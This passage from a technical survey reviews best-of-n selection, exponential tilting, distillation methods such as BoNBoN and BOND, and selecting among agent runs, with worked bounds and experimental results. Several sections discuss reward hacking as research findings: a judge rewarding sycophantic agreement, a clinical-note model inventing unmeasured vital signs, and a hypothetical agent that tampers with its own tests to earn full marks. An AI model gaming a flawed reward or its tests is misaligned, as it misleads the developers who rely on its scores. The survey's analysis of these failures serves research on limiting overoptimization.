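*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the regret of soft best-of-n, which picks among the n samples with probabilities proportional to exp(λ·r). The paper converts both the true and proxy rewards to quantiles, so an error counts only if it changes the ranking. The bound has three terms: one is a measure of proxy error times a coverage factor, one shrinks as n grows, and one shrinks as λ grows.

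The error measure is the root-mean-square error at λ = 0 and rises toward the largest error on any output as λ goes to infinity. Ordinary best-of-n is the infinite-λ case, so its bound contains that largest error. Soft best-of-n has the smaller bound when the reduction in the error term exceeds the third term, but ordinary best-of-n does when the proxy is perfect. Unlike Huang's bound, neither bound grows with n.

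These comparisons are between upper bounds, which can be too loose to be informative. With the overrated outputs, the proxy's largest error is nearly 1, and the coverage factor is at least 11 because the outputs the proxy scores highest have a base probability of 1%. The bound on regret is then over 10, although regret cannot exceed 1.

The experiments are more persuasive. Aminian and colleagues sampled from OLMo-2 1B on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and used a language model's harmlessness judgments as the true reward. With ArmoRM as the proxy reward, harmlessness rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8 as n increased. With a weaker proxy, Beaver 7B, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. Scores with Beaver 7B were all close to 0.5, so even the best setting gained little.

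### How much gain the comparison data allow

Errors in a reward model come partly from limited training data. Aouad and colleagues ask how much gain M human comparisons can support, whatever method turns them into a policy. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The gain over a base policy that ignores rewards is at most

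σ·√( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the KL from that base policy.

The part with K is the earlier square-root bound. The other part comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of them suit any one prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best possible policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that highest draw is at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Limited data therefore restrict any policy in much the same way that a limited n restricts best-of-n.

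If M is 300,000 and p is 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4, so the gain can't exceed 3.6σ, and KL beyond 6.4 nats doesn't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to only 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and policy that come within a constant factor of the bound by comparing every pair in a fixed set of about √(2M) responses. The bound also holds for noisy labels. It explains why gains level off, but it doesn't predict the fall in gold reward seen in overoptimized policies.

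They tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat-comparison site. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached.

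With best-of-n and the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in this peak gain, while lines in √M and M explained 80% and 57%. With a tilt, approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, the line in √(log M) explained 99.1%. The fits for the larger proxies were also almost the same for the two methods, with R² of 0.989 for both at 1.7 billion parameters, and 0.972 and 0.970 at 4 billion.

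These results clearly rule out fast growth with M, but they only weakly favour √(log M) over log M, which explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy. When a third of the labels were wrong, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range. The experiment also doesn't test the mechanism in the theory, where data about one response give no information about others. The proxies scored responses to prompts they had never seen, so all of their gain came from generalization.

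The fits for the two methods are nearly identical, so their peaks grow with data in the same way. This doesn't show that the methods return similar outputs. It also doesn't show that they do equally well at a badly chosen strength, because the researchers used gold rewards to find each peak.

### Choosing n or λ to stop before the decline

Khalaf and colleagues propose using a small set of gold scores to choose the strength, which they call hedging. The effect of a good choice is large in a variant of the overrated-outputs example. Let the true reward equal the proxy's quantile, except that the top 1% of outputs by proxy score are worthless and have a true reward of 0. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

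n/(n+1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

A single sample has an average true reward of 0.49. With best-of-n sampling, the average peaks at 0.81 for n = 9 or 10 and falls back to 0.49 at n = 69, although the proxy reward keeps rising. With exponential tilting by proxy quantile, the average peaks at almost the same value, 0.805, at a strength of about 11.

For the tilt, the derivative of the average true reward with respect to λ is the covariance between true reward and proxy reward under the tilted policy. The peak is where this covariance reaches zero. At that strength, a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true reward among the policy's outputs. Khalaf and colleagues use this condition for soft best-of-n and derive similar ones for ordinary best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts proxy scores to quantiles and solves for the strength that meets the condition.

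They justify the search with a theorem stating that true reward, as a function of strength, either always moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 70th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for those above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n's average true reward then rises to 0.47 at n = 6, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, and climbs toward 1 after that, so it has two turning points. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true reward has at most one peak or valley as a function of proxy quantile. Otherwise, HedgeTune could settle on the wrong turning point. The theorem also allows true reward to keep rising, so it doesn't establish that hacking is inevitable, although its title suggests this.

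In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made true reward fall as proxy reward rose within the top-scoring group. When this group was 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. They also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on labels from a larger reward model, using up to 80,000 comparisons and, in some runs, 25% label noise. Where true reward rose and then fell, they could find its peak and keep soft best-of-n there as n grew. Where the proxy was wrong throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which returns the base model.

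Hedging limits the harm but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. It also requires gold scores for enough outputs from the region where the proxy fails. If one in a hundred base outputs is bad, a random sample of 50 will contain no bad outputs about 60% of the time.

### Labelling the outputs that optimization would find

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (October 2026) addresses this sampling problem for a developer who can afford a few expert labels and will use them to correct a cheap automated judge before training against it. Developers usually label samples from the current model, which seldom include the rare outputs that the judge overrates. The paper proposes drawing the outputs to label from a distribution called the envelope instead.

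The envelope combines the tilts by all rewards within a set distance of the judge's. It assigns each output the highest probability that any of these tilts gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. It covers the outputs that the trained model might favour, whichever nearby reward turns out to be right.

This choice minimizes a bound on how much the final policy loses. If the final policy is the corrected judge's tilt, its shortfall in the KL-penalized objective under the true reward is at most the product of λ/2, a coverage factor, and the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the labelled distribution. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any possible tilt and its probability of being sampled for a label. A classical result of Shtarkov from data compression shows that no other way of sampling has a smaller coverage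 factor.

For one natural choice of distance, the envelope has a closed form that needs only the probabilities of the model trained against the uncorrected judge. The envelope flattens that model's distribution, raising rare outputs relative to common ones. A developer can therefore sample from that model and accept each output with a probability computed from its likelihood. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which usually can't be verified, and that training produces an exact tilt.

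The benefit is easiest to calculate if a label corrects the judge only on the output it covers. Suppose bad outputs come in K equally likely kinds with a total base probability of 1%. Finding every kind then takes on the order of a hundred times as many labels with base samples as with envelope samples. The experiments test this on two tasks.

The controlled task tested sycophancy. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the tilt could be computed exactly, at λ = 4. The untilted model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and tilting by the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. After correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's own samples, the error rate was still above 33%. With 256 labels on envelope samples,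 it was 2.1%. No model was trained, so this difference came entirely from which samples were labeled.

The other task was writing clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. A judge scored the notes of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for completeness, which created an incentive to invent vital signs that nobody had measured. GPT-5.6 Terra served as the reference in place of physicians, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's scoring rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The model was then trained against each revised judge with DPO.

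When the eight notes came from the base model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and reference quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the notes came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658. The gap in quality between the two trained models was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Nearly all of this gap came from the first model's drop in quality, since the second scored only 0.007 above the untrained model.

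## How far selection and training can move a model

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, so its KL divergence from that model is at most log n. Reaching a divergence of K nats by selection therefore takes at least exp(K) samples for every output the user sees. Training needs its samples only once, and afterwards each output takes one sample, however far the policy has moved.

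Each doubling of n raises the cap on KL by log 2, or 0.69 nats. The cap reaches 3 nats at n = 20, 6 nats at about 400 and 10 nats at about 22,000. With continuous rewards, the KL is almost one nat below the cap, so reaching a given KL takes nearly e times as many samples. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats in training, and best-of-n would need roughly 1,100 to 60,000 samples per output to reach the same KL. Even then, the two policies could behave quite differently, because KL is a poor way to compare policies produced by different methods.

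### How many samples are enough

Policies need at least exp(K) samples, and some need many more. Sriraman and Block prove that if a policy makes no output more than M times as likely as the base model does, the win rate of best-of-n is at most ½·exp(−n/M) below the policy's. At n = 3M, the shortfall is at most 2.5 percentage points.

The proof compares best-of-n with rejection sampling. Rejection sampling draws n base samples and accepts each with probability equal to its policy probability divided by M times its base probability. An accepted sample follows the policy exactly, and the chance of accepting none is at most exp(−n/M). Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of the same n samples, so its score is at least as high as that of any accepted sample.

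The sample count in this guarantee depends on the largest ratio, whereas KL is the average log ratio over the policy's outputs. So exp(K) is a good guide to the sample count only if most of the policy's outputs have a log ratio near K.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a similar result for estimating averages under a target distribution by reweighting base samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this method to compute their frontier. If the log ratio varies little under the target, about exp(K) samples are necessary and sufficient. If it typically varies by s, the threshold spreads over a range extending a factor of about exp(s) in each direction.

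For example, suppose an output has 100 positions, each independently A or B with probability 1/2 under the base model. A target that picks A three times in four at every position has a KL of 13.1 nats, so estimating averages under it takes about 480,000 samples. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.8, so the true requirement could differ by a factor of a hundred. The usual calculation, based on the variance of the weights, gives 1.25¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 4.9 billion. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which studies the estimation of rare events, attributes the gap to the logarithm in the KL, which reduces the influence of rare, very large weights. The guarantee in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* relies on the same variance, which helps explain why it requires so many samples for strong tilts.

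### A behaviour with a base probability of one in a million

In the earlier example, the base model produces the highest-reward output once in a million samples. Best-of-n needs an n of about 693,000 to return that output half the time, and best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million.

The policy that shows the behaviour half the time has a KL of only 6.2 nats. The rule of thumb therefore gives exp(6.2), or about 500 samples, but best-of-n needs 693,000. The rule fails because no output has a log ratio near the average. The log ratio is 13.1 for the rare behaviour and −0.69 for everything else. Doubling n from 693,000 raises the probability from 50% to 75% and the KL from 6.2 to 9.8 nats. The doubling rule limits only how much the cap grows, and the KL can grow faster while it is well below the cap, which is 14.1 nats at the doubled n.

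An exponential tilt needs no samples in principle. It has to multiply the odds of the behaviour by a million, so λ times the reward advantage must be about 13.8 if all other outputs have the same score. At λ = 10, an advantage of 1.38 is enough. The required advantage is larger when the other scores vary, because the tilt also favours the best of the others. If those scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the behaviour has to score 6.4 standard deviations above their mean at λ = 10.

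A training run can't jump straight to this tilt, because reinforcement learning estimates each update from sampled outputs, and an unsampled output contributes nothing to the estimate. A run that draws 10,000 samples from a policy near the base model has a 1% chance of sampling the behaviour at all. Selection has the same limit, since it can only return an output that was drawn. The ideal tilt still gives the behaviour half the probability, so the trained policy can be very far from the tilt.

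Training can make a behaviour more likely even when it is too rare to appear in samples, which selection among whole outputs can't do. This can happen in two ways. First, all outputs depend on the same weights, so rewarding other outputs may make the behaviour more likely, though it may also make it less likely. Second, rewards for partial success can build the behaviour up. Suppose it consists of six steps, each with a 10% chance given the ones before. If the reward gives credit for each step, training can raise each chance to 90%, and the full sequence then appears 53% of the time. If the reward is given only for the full sequence, the run must first produce all six steps by chance, which initially happens about once in a million outputs.

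### Rounds of selection

Repeating selection can also move a model further because, by the earlier quantile argument, applying best-of-n to best-of-m outputs is the same as best-of-(n·m).

Selection becomes powerful when a model learns to reproduce the winners with a single sample, which is called distillation. The next round then starts from the improved model. With perfect distillation, five rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,048,576, but each round needs only 16 samples per training example. The table shows the one-in-a-million behaviour through the rounds.

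| Round | Equivalent n | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65% |

Perfect distillation is a strong assumption in the early rounds. With 10,000 prompts, round one draws 160,000 samples, and there is an 85% chance that the behaviour appears in none of them. The student model then has no examples from which to learn to raise the probability from 1 in a million to 16 in a million. It still takes on the order of a million samples for the behaviour to first appear, though amplifying it after that takes relatively little sampling.

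### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

The obvious way to distil best-of-n is to fine-tune on its winners. Gui and colleagues tried this with Pythia-2.8B, using the best of eight samples per prompt, and saw only marginal improvement over the base model. Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the eight. They prove that, with continuous rewards, best-of-n raises the log odds of the best sample against the worst by an average of

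(n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)),

which is 18.15 for n = 8. One term in the BoNBoN loss pushes the model's log odds toward this value. Like the DPO loss, that term alone lets both samples become less likely, and in practice the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The loss therefore has another term that keeps the best samples likely.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and Reddit summaries, with DPO and IPO as baselines. BoNBoN had the best tradeoff between win rate and drift, whether drift was measured by estimated KL or by response length. Some baselines reached similar win rates, but their responses were nearly twice as long on average. The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the experiments show how well each method optimizes a known reward, but not how well it works when the reward is flawed.

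Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use PPO to minimize KL(policy || best-of-n). They show that the negative of this KL is at least

(n−1) · (average of log F) − KL(policy || base).

This is the KL-penalized objective with the log quantile as its reward and β = 1/(n−1), as described earlier. F is estimated by scoring 200 base samples per prompt once, before training. Because n is then only a multiplier, raising it requires no further sampling.

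That saving has a limit. An estimate from 200 samples can't distinguish between outputs in the top half per cent, and a policy that samples only from that group, in the base model's proportions, has a KL of log 200, or 5.3 nats, from the base model. Best-of-n reaches the same KL at n of about 550. Amini and colleagues compared their estimates with ones from 600 samples and found no significant difference on any of 5,000 prompts once they used 250. But their test measures the largest gap between two quantile curves, so it is a weak check on the extreme top. In their summarization experiment they also fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, but that curve is only an extrapolation at the extreme top.

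They first trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and plotted every fine-tuned model by KL and win rate. Of the models on the resulting frontier, 50% came from their method, 42% from DPO, 4% from PPO and 4% from BoNBoN. When they used average reward instead of win rate, the shares were 50%, 10%, 33% and 7%, in the same order. Best-of-n itself did better than all of them.

Amini and colleagues compared models at several sampling temperatures on Reddit summaries, using Pythia-2.8B and n = 100. Their method clearly beat ordinary KL-penalized PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. Training shapes the distribution that the model samples from at temperature 1, so the theory doesn't apply at the lower temperatures where their method did better. Best-of-100 beat both at every temperature, but it had to generate a hundred times as much text.

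#### Imitating a moving target

Sessa and colleagues found that minimizing only one direction of KL leaves the other large. Minimizing KL(policy || best-of-n) tends to concentrate the policy on a few good outputs, while minimizing KL(best-of-n || policy), as training on the winners does, tends to spread it too widely. Their method, BOND, minimizes a weighted average of the two divergences.

In practice BOND trains in the small best-of-two steps described earlier. The two candidates come from the "anchor", a recent version of the model whose weights are a running average of the model's weights. For each prompt, training needs one sample from the current model and two from the anchor. The model learns to imitate the better anchor sample. Its own sample gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor samples, and 0 otherwise.

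The constant log 16 makes the average reward match the log quantile at the median. An output at anchor quantile F scores below both anchor samples with probability (1−F)², so its average reward is −log 16 · (1−F)², which equals log ½ at the median. At the 1st percentile, the average reward is −2.7 while the log quantile is −4.6, so this approximation penalizes the worst outputs less than best-of-two would.

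On a summarization task with a T5 model, training toward a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target levelled off early, while the repeated version kept improving along essentially the same reward-versus-KL curve. With Gemma 7B, the repeated method reached higher reward at a given KL than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with any of four KL penalties from 0.001 to 1. It also scored higher on GSM8K maths problems (54.2 against 45.4) and on the science benchmark GPQA (31.2 against 26.6), with gains of about one point on two other benchmarks. Sessa and colleagues report the best of several checkpoints for each method, so the individual scores are probably biased upward.

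A claimed advantage of repeatedly training a model to match its own best-of-two output is that nobody has to choose n in advance, because reward and KL keep rising. However, each ideal step doubles the effective n. If the reward is flawed, someone has to notice when the gold reward peaks and stop training there.

### Training a model that will later be sampled with best-of-n

Training and selection multiply each other's effects. If training raises the probability of the one-in-a-million behaviour to 1%, best-of-16 from the trained model returns it about 15% of the time. Developers who plan to use best-of-n on a trained model can therefore consider what objective to train it on with that in mind.

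Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, compare best-of-n from the trained model with best-of-n from the base model, and maximize the win rate minus β times the trained model's KL from the base. Let G(u) be the probability that an output of the trained model falls at or below the base model's quantile u. The best of n such outputs falls at or below u with probability G(u)ⁿ, and the base model's best-of-n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. With continuous rewards, the win rate is therefore

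1 − n · ∫ G(u)ⁿ · uⁿ⁻¹ du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Differentiating gives the value of moving a little probability to quantile u:

Φ(u) = −n² · ∫ G(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · vⁿ⁻¹ dv, from u to 1.

The optimal policy is an exponential tilt with Φ as its reward. Since Φ depends on the policy through G, Balashankar and colleagues iterate until Φ and the policy are consistent.

When training barely moves the model, G(u) is close to u, so Φ is proportional to u²ⁿ⁻¹ plus a constant. For best-of-four, the power term is u⁷, the seventh power of the quantile, which is 0.008 for a median output and 0.93 for one at the 99th percentile. Training should therefore treat median and terrible outputs almost alike, since the later selection will usually discard both.

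In this small-KL regime, a training reward achieves a share of the possible gain equal to its correlation with u⁷ over base samples. The plain quantile u, which is optimal if users see single samples, achieves 75%. The log quantile, the target of best-of-n distillation, achieves 48% because it mostly discourages bad outputs. The exponential exp(10u) achieves 99%, which fits the numerical result from Balashankar and colleagues that this reward is almost as good as the exact solution for best-of-four.

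The same reasoning applies in reverse when an attacker tries a harmful prompt n times and keeps the worst answer. The ideal reward is then close to −(1−u)²ⁿ⁻¹, and training concentrates on the bottom of the distribution.

The experiments used PaLM-2 S, with 100 base samples per prompt to estimate quantiles and the larger PaLM-2 M as the judge. The win rate was higher than the best existing method's by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries under best-of-four, and by up to 5% on harmlessness under worst-of-four. These are the largest gaps along the curves of win rate against KL, and the judge's choices matched human preferences only 76% to 78% of the time, so the improvement is real but modest. The exponential reward also beat the methods without such a transformation at n = 2 and n = 32, which matters because a developer may not know n in advance.

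### Selecting in blocks

Selection takes much less compute if it happens several times within one output. The sampler draws n candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. KL adds up over blocks, so each selection has to supply only part of the total.

In the 100-position example, if the reward is the number of As, the base model averages 50, and selecting among whole outputs takes about 3.5 million samples to average 75. Splitting the output into ten blocks of ten positions and using best-of-12 in each block also gives an average of 75, with only as many tokens as 12 complete outputs. Choosing the best of 12 complete outputs would average only about 58 As.

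The block method has a KL of 15.0 nats, compared with 13.1 for the tilt with the same reward, so it is close to the frontier but not on it. It gets this close with a practical n because exp(K) now applies to each block's 1.5 nats instead of the whole output's 15.

The saving depends on scoring each block before the output is finished. This is easy when the reward is the number of As in the output. When the reward is a check on a final answer, the sampler has to estimate the eventual reward from a partial output, and errors in the estimate can make it discard the best continuation early.

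Selecting in blocks also removes the factor-n protection against a flawed reward. Ten rounds of best-of-12 can make a particular sequence up to 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, times as likely. Selection within a block can make an exploit that fits inside it at most 12 times as likely, but an exploit that builds up gradually, raising the score in every block, can gain up to that factor each time.

### Keeping the best of n agent runs

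An agent is a model that acts in steps, for example by running code or browsing websites, and receives the results. Developers can start n runs on the same task, grade them and keep the best. The same analysis applies if we treat the whole record of a run as one output y.

Suppose an agent tampers with its own tests in one run in 10,000, and the grader gives such runs full marks. Best-of-15 sampling then returns a tampered run at most 0.15% of the time. But if the agent solves a hard task honestly only once in 100,000 runs, a passing run is ten times as likely to involve tampering as an honest solution, and selection doesn't change that ratio.

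The cap applies only to the run the developer keeps. If runs can send emails or spend money, the discarded ones may have done so too.

The factor n comes from a union bound, which requires every run to follow the base distribution but doesn't require the runs to be independent. Runs that share their randomness meet this requirement, though they gain less from selection, since 15 identical runs are no better than one. Runs that read each other's files may not meet it. If one agent finds an exploit and the others copy it, the exploit's probability in the copying runs depends little on its base probability.

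Feedback between tasks also makes the accounting invalid. Suppose the system stores each winning run in a memory that later agents consult. At 15 runs per task, the one-in-10,000 exploit first wins after about 670 tasks, and every later agent can look it up. If the developer trains on the winning runs, the factors multiply, as described under rounds of selection. A low cap on each task then gives little assurance about the hundredth task, and a developer would need to track how far the current agent has moved from the original one.

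### Sampling from the tilt with fixed weights

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply selection partway through agent runs, with the aim of sampling from the exponential tilt without changing the model. This suits proprietary models, whose weights most developers can't train. The method uses sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that run many simulations in parallel and periodically copy the promising ones:

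1. Start 15 runs of the same agent on one task.
2. At chosen steps, use a separate "value" model to predict how much reward each run will still earn.
3. Draw 15 runs with replacement, favouring those with a higher predicted total, so that good runs get copied and poor ones disappear.
4. Continue to the end and return the run with the highest reward.

To make the method exact, the value model should predict the soft value described earlier, divided by β. A weighted draw from the finished runs then converges to the tilt as the number of runs grows. Hwang and colleagues instead train the value model on ordinary future reward, partly because that needs only one completed run per training example. The earlier example with X and W showed that soft value and ordinary future reward can favour different continuations.

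They tested it on shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and Minecraft-style crafting (TextCraft). The table gives scores out of 1 for some of the models, all using the same prompting method.

| Task and model | One run | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
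| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Selection cannot help when none of the sampled runs succeeds, as the best-of-15 column illustrates. If Llama had the same 10.2% chance of success on every TextCraft task, at least one of 15 runs would succeed 80% of the time. The actual score is 0.296, so most of its successes must come from a minority of tasks, and on many others 15 runs seldom include a success. Agentic Monte Carlo gains most here because it can build on runs that are partly right.

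With GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, the method did worse than best-of-15. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this model's runs were too short and too similar for the value model to learn from, so it sometimes pruned promising ones. The value model needs training. When they prompted an untrained model for the estimates instead, the results fell below best-of-15 about as often as they beat it.

In most settings, 15 runs with this method matched best-of-20. On SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini with this method beat best-of-15 with GPT-5.1 at a third of the price ($0.06 against $0.18 per task). On the other two benchmarks it scored slightly lower, at about half the price or less.

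These scores are for the best of the 15 runs, not one weighted draw, so they don't measure the tilt. On SciWorld, the method overtook a Qwen-2.5-3B agent trained with GRPO once it used 25 runs of the untrained agent. However, the GRPO scores come from another paper, and a trained agent needs only one run per task. The result supports the accounting above, in which reinforcement learning uses extra compute during training and selection uses it on every task.

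The target is also slightly off when the environment is random, because Hwang and colleagues tilt whole runs, including the environment's responses. This is the problem with lucky search results described earlier. Copying a run halfway through also requires copying its environment, which is possible for a simulated shop but not for a real inbox or bank account.
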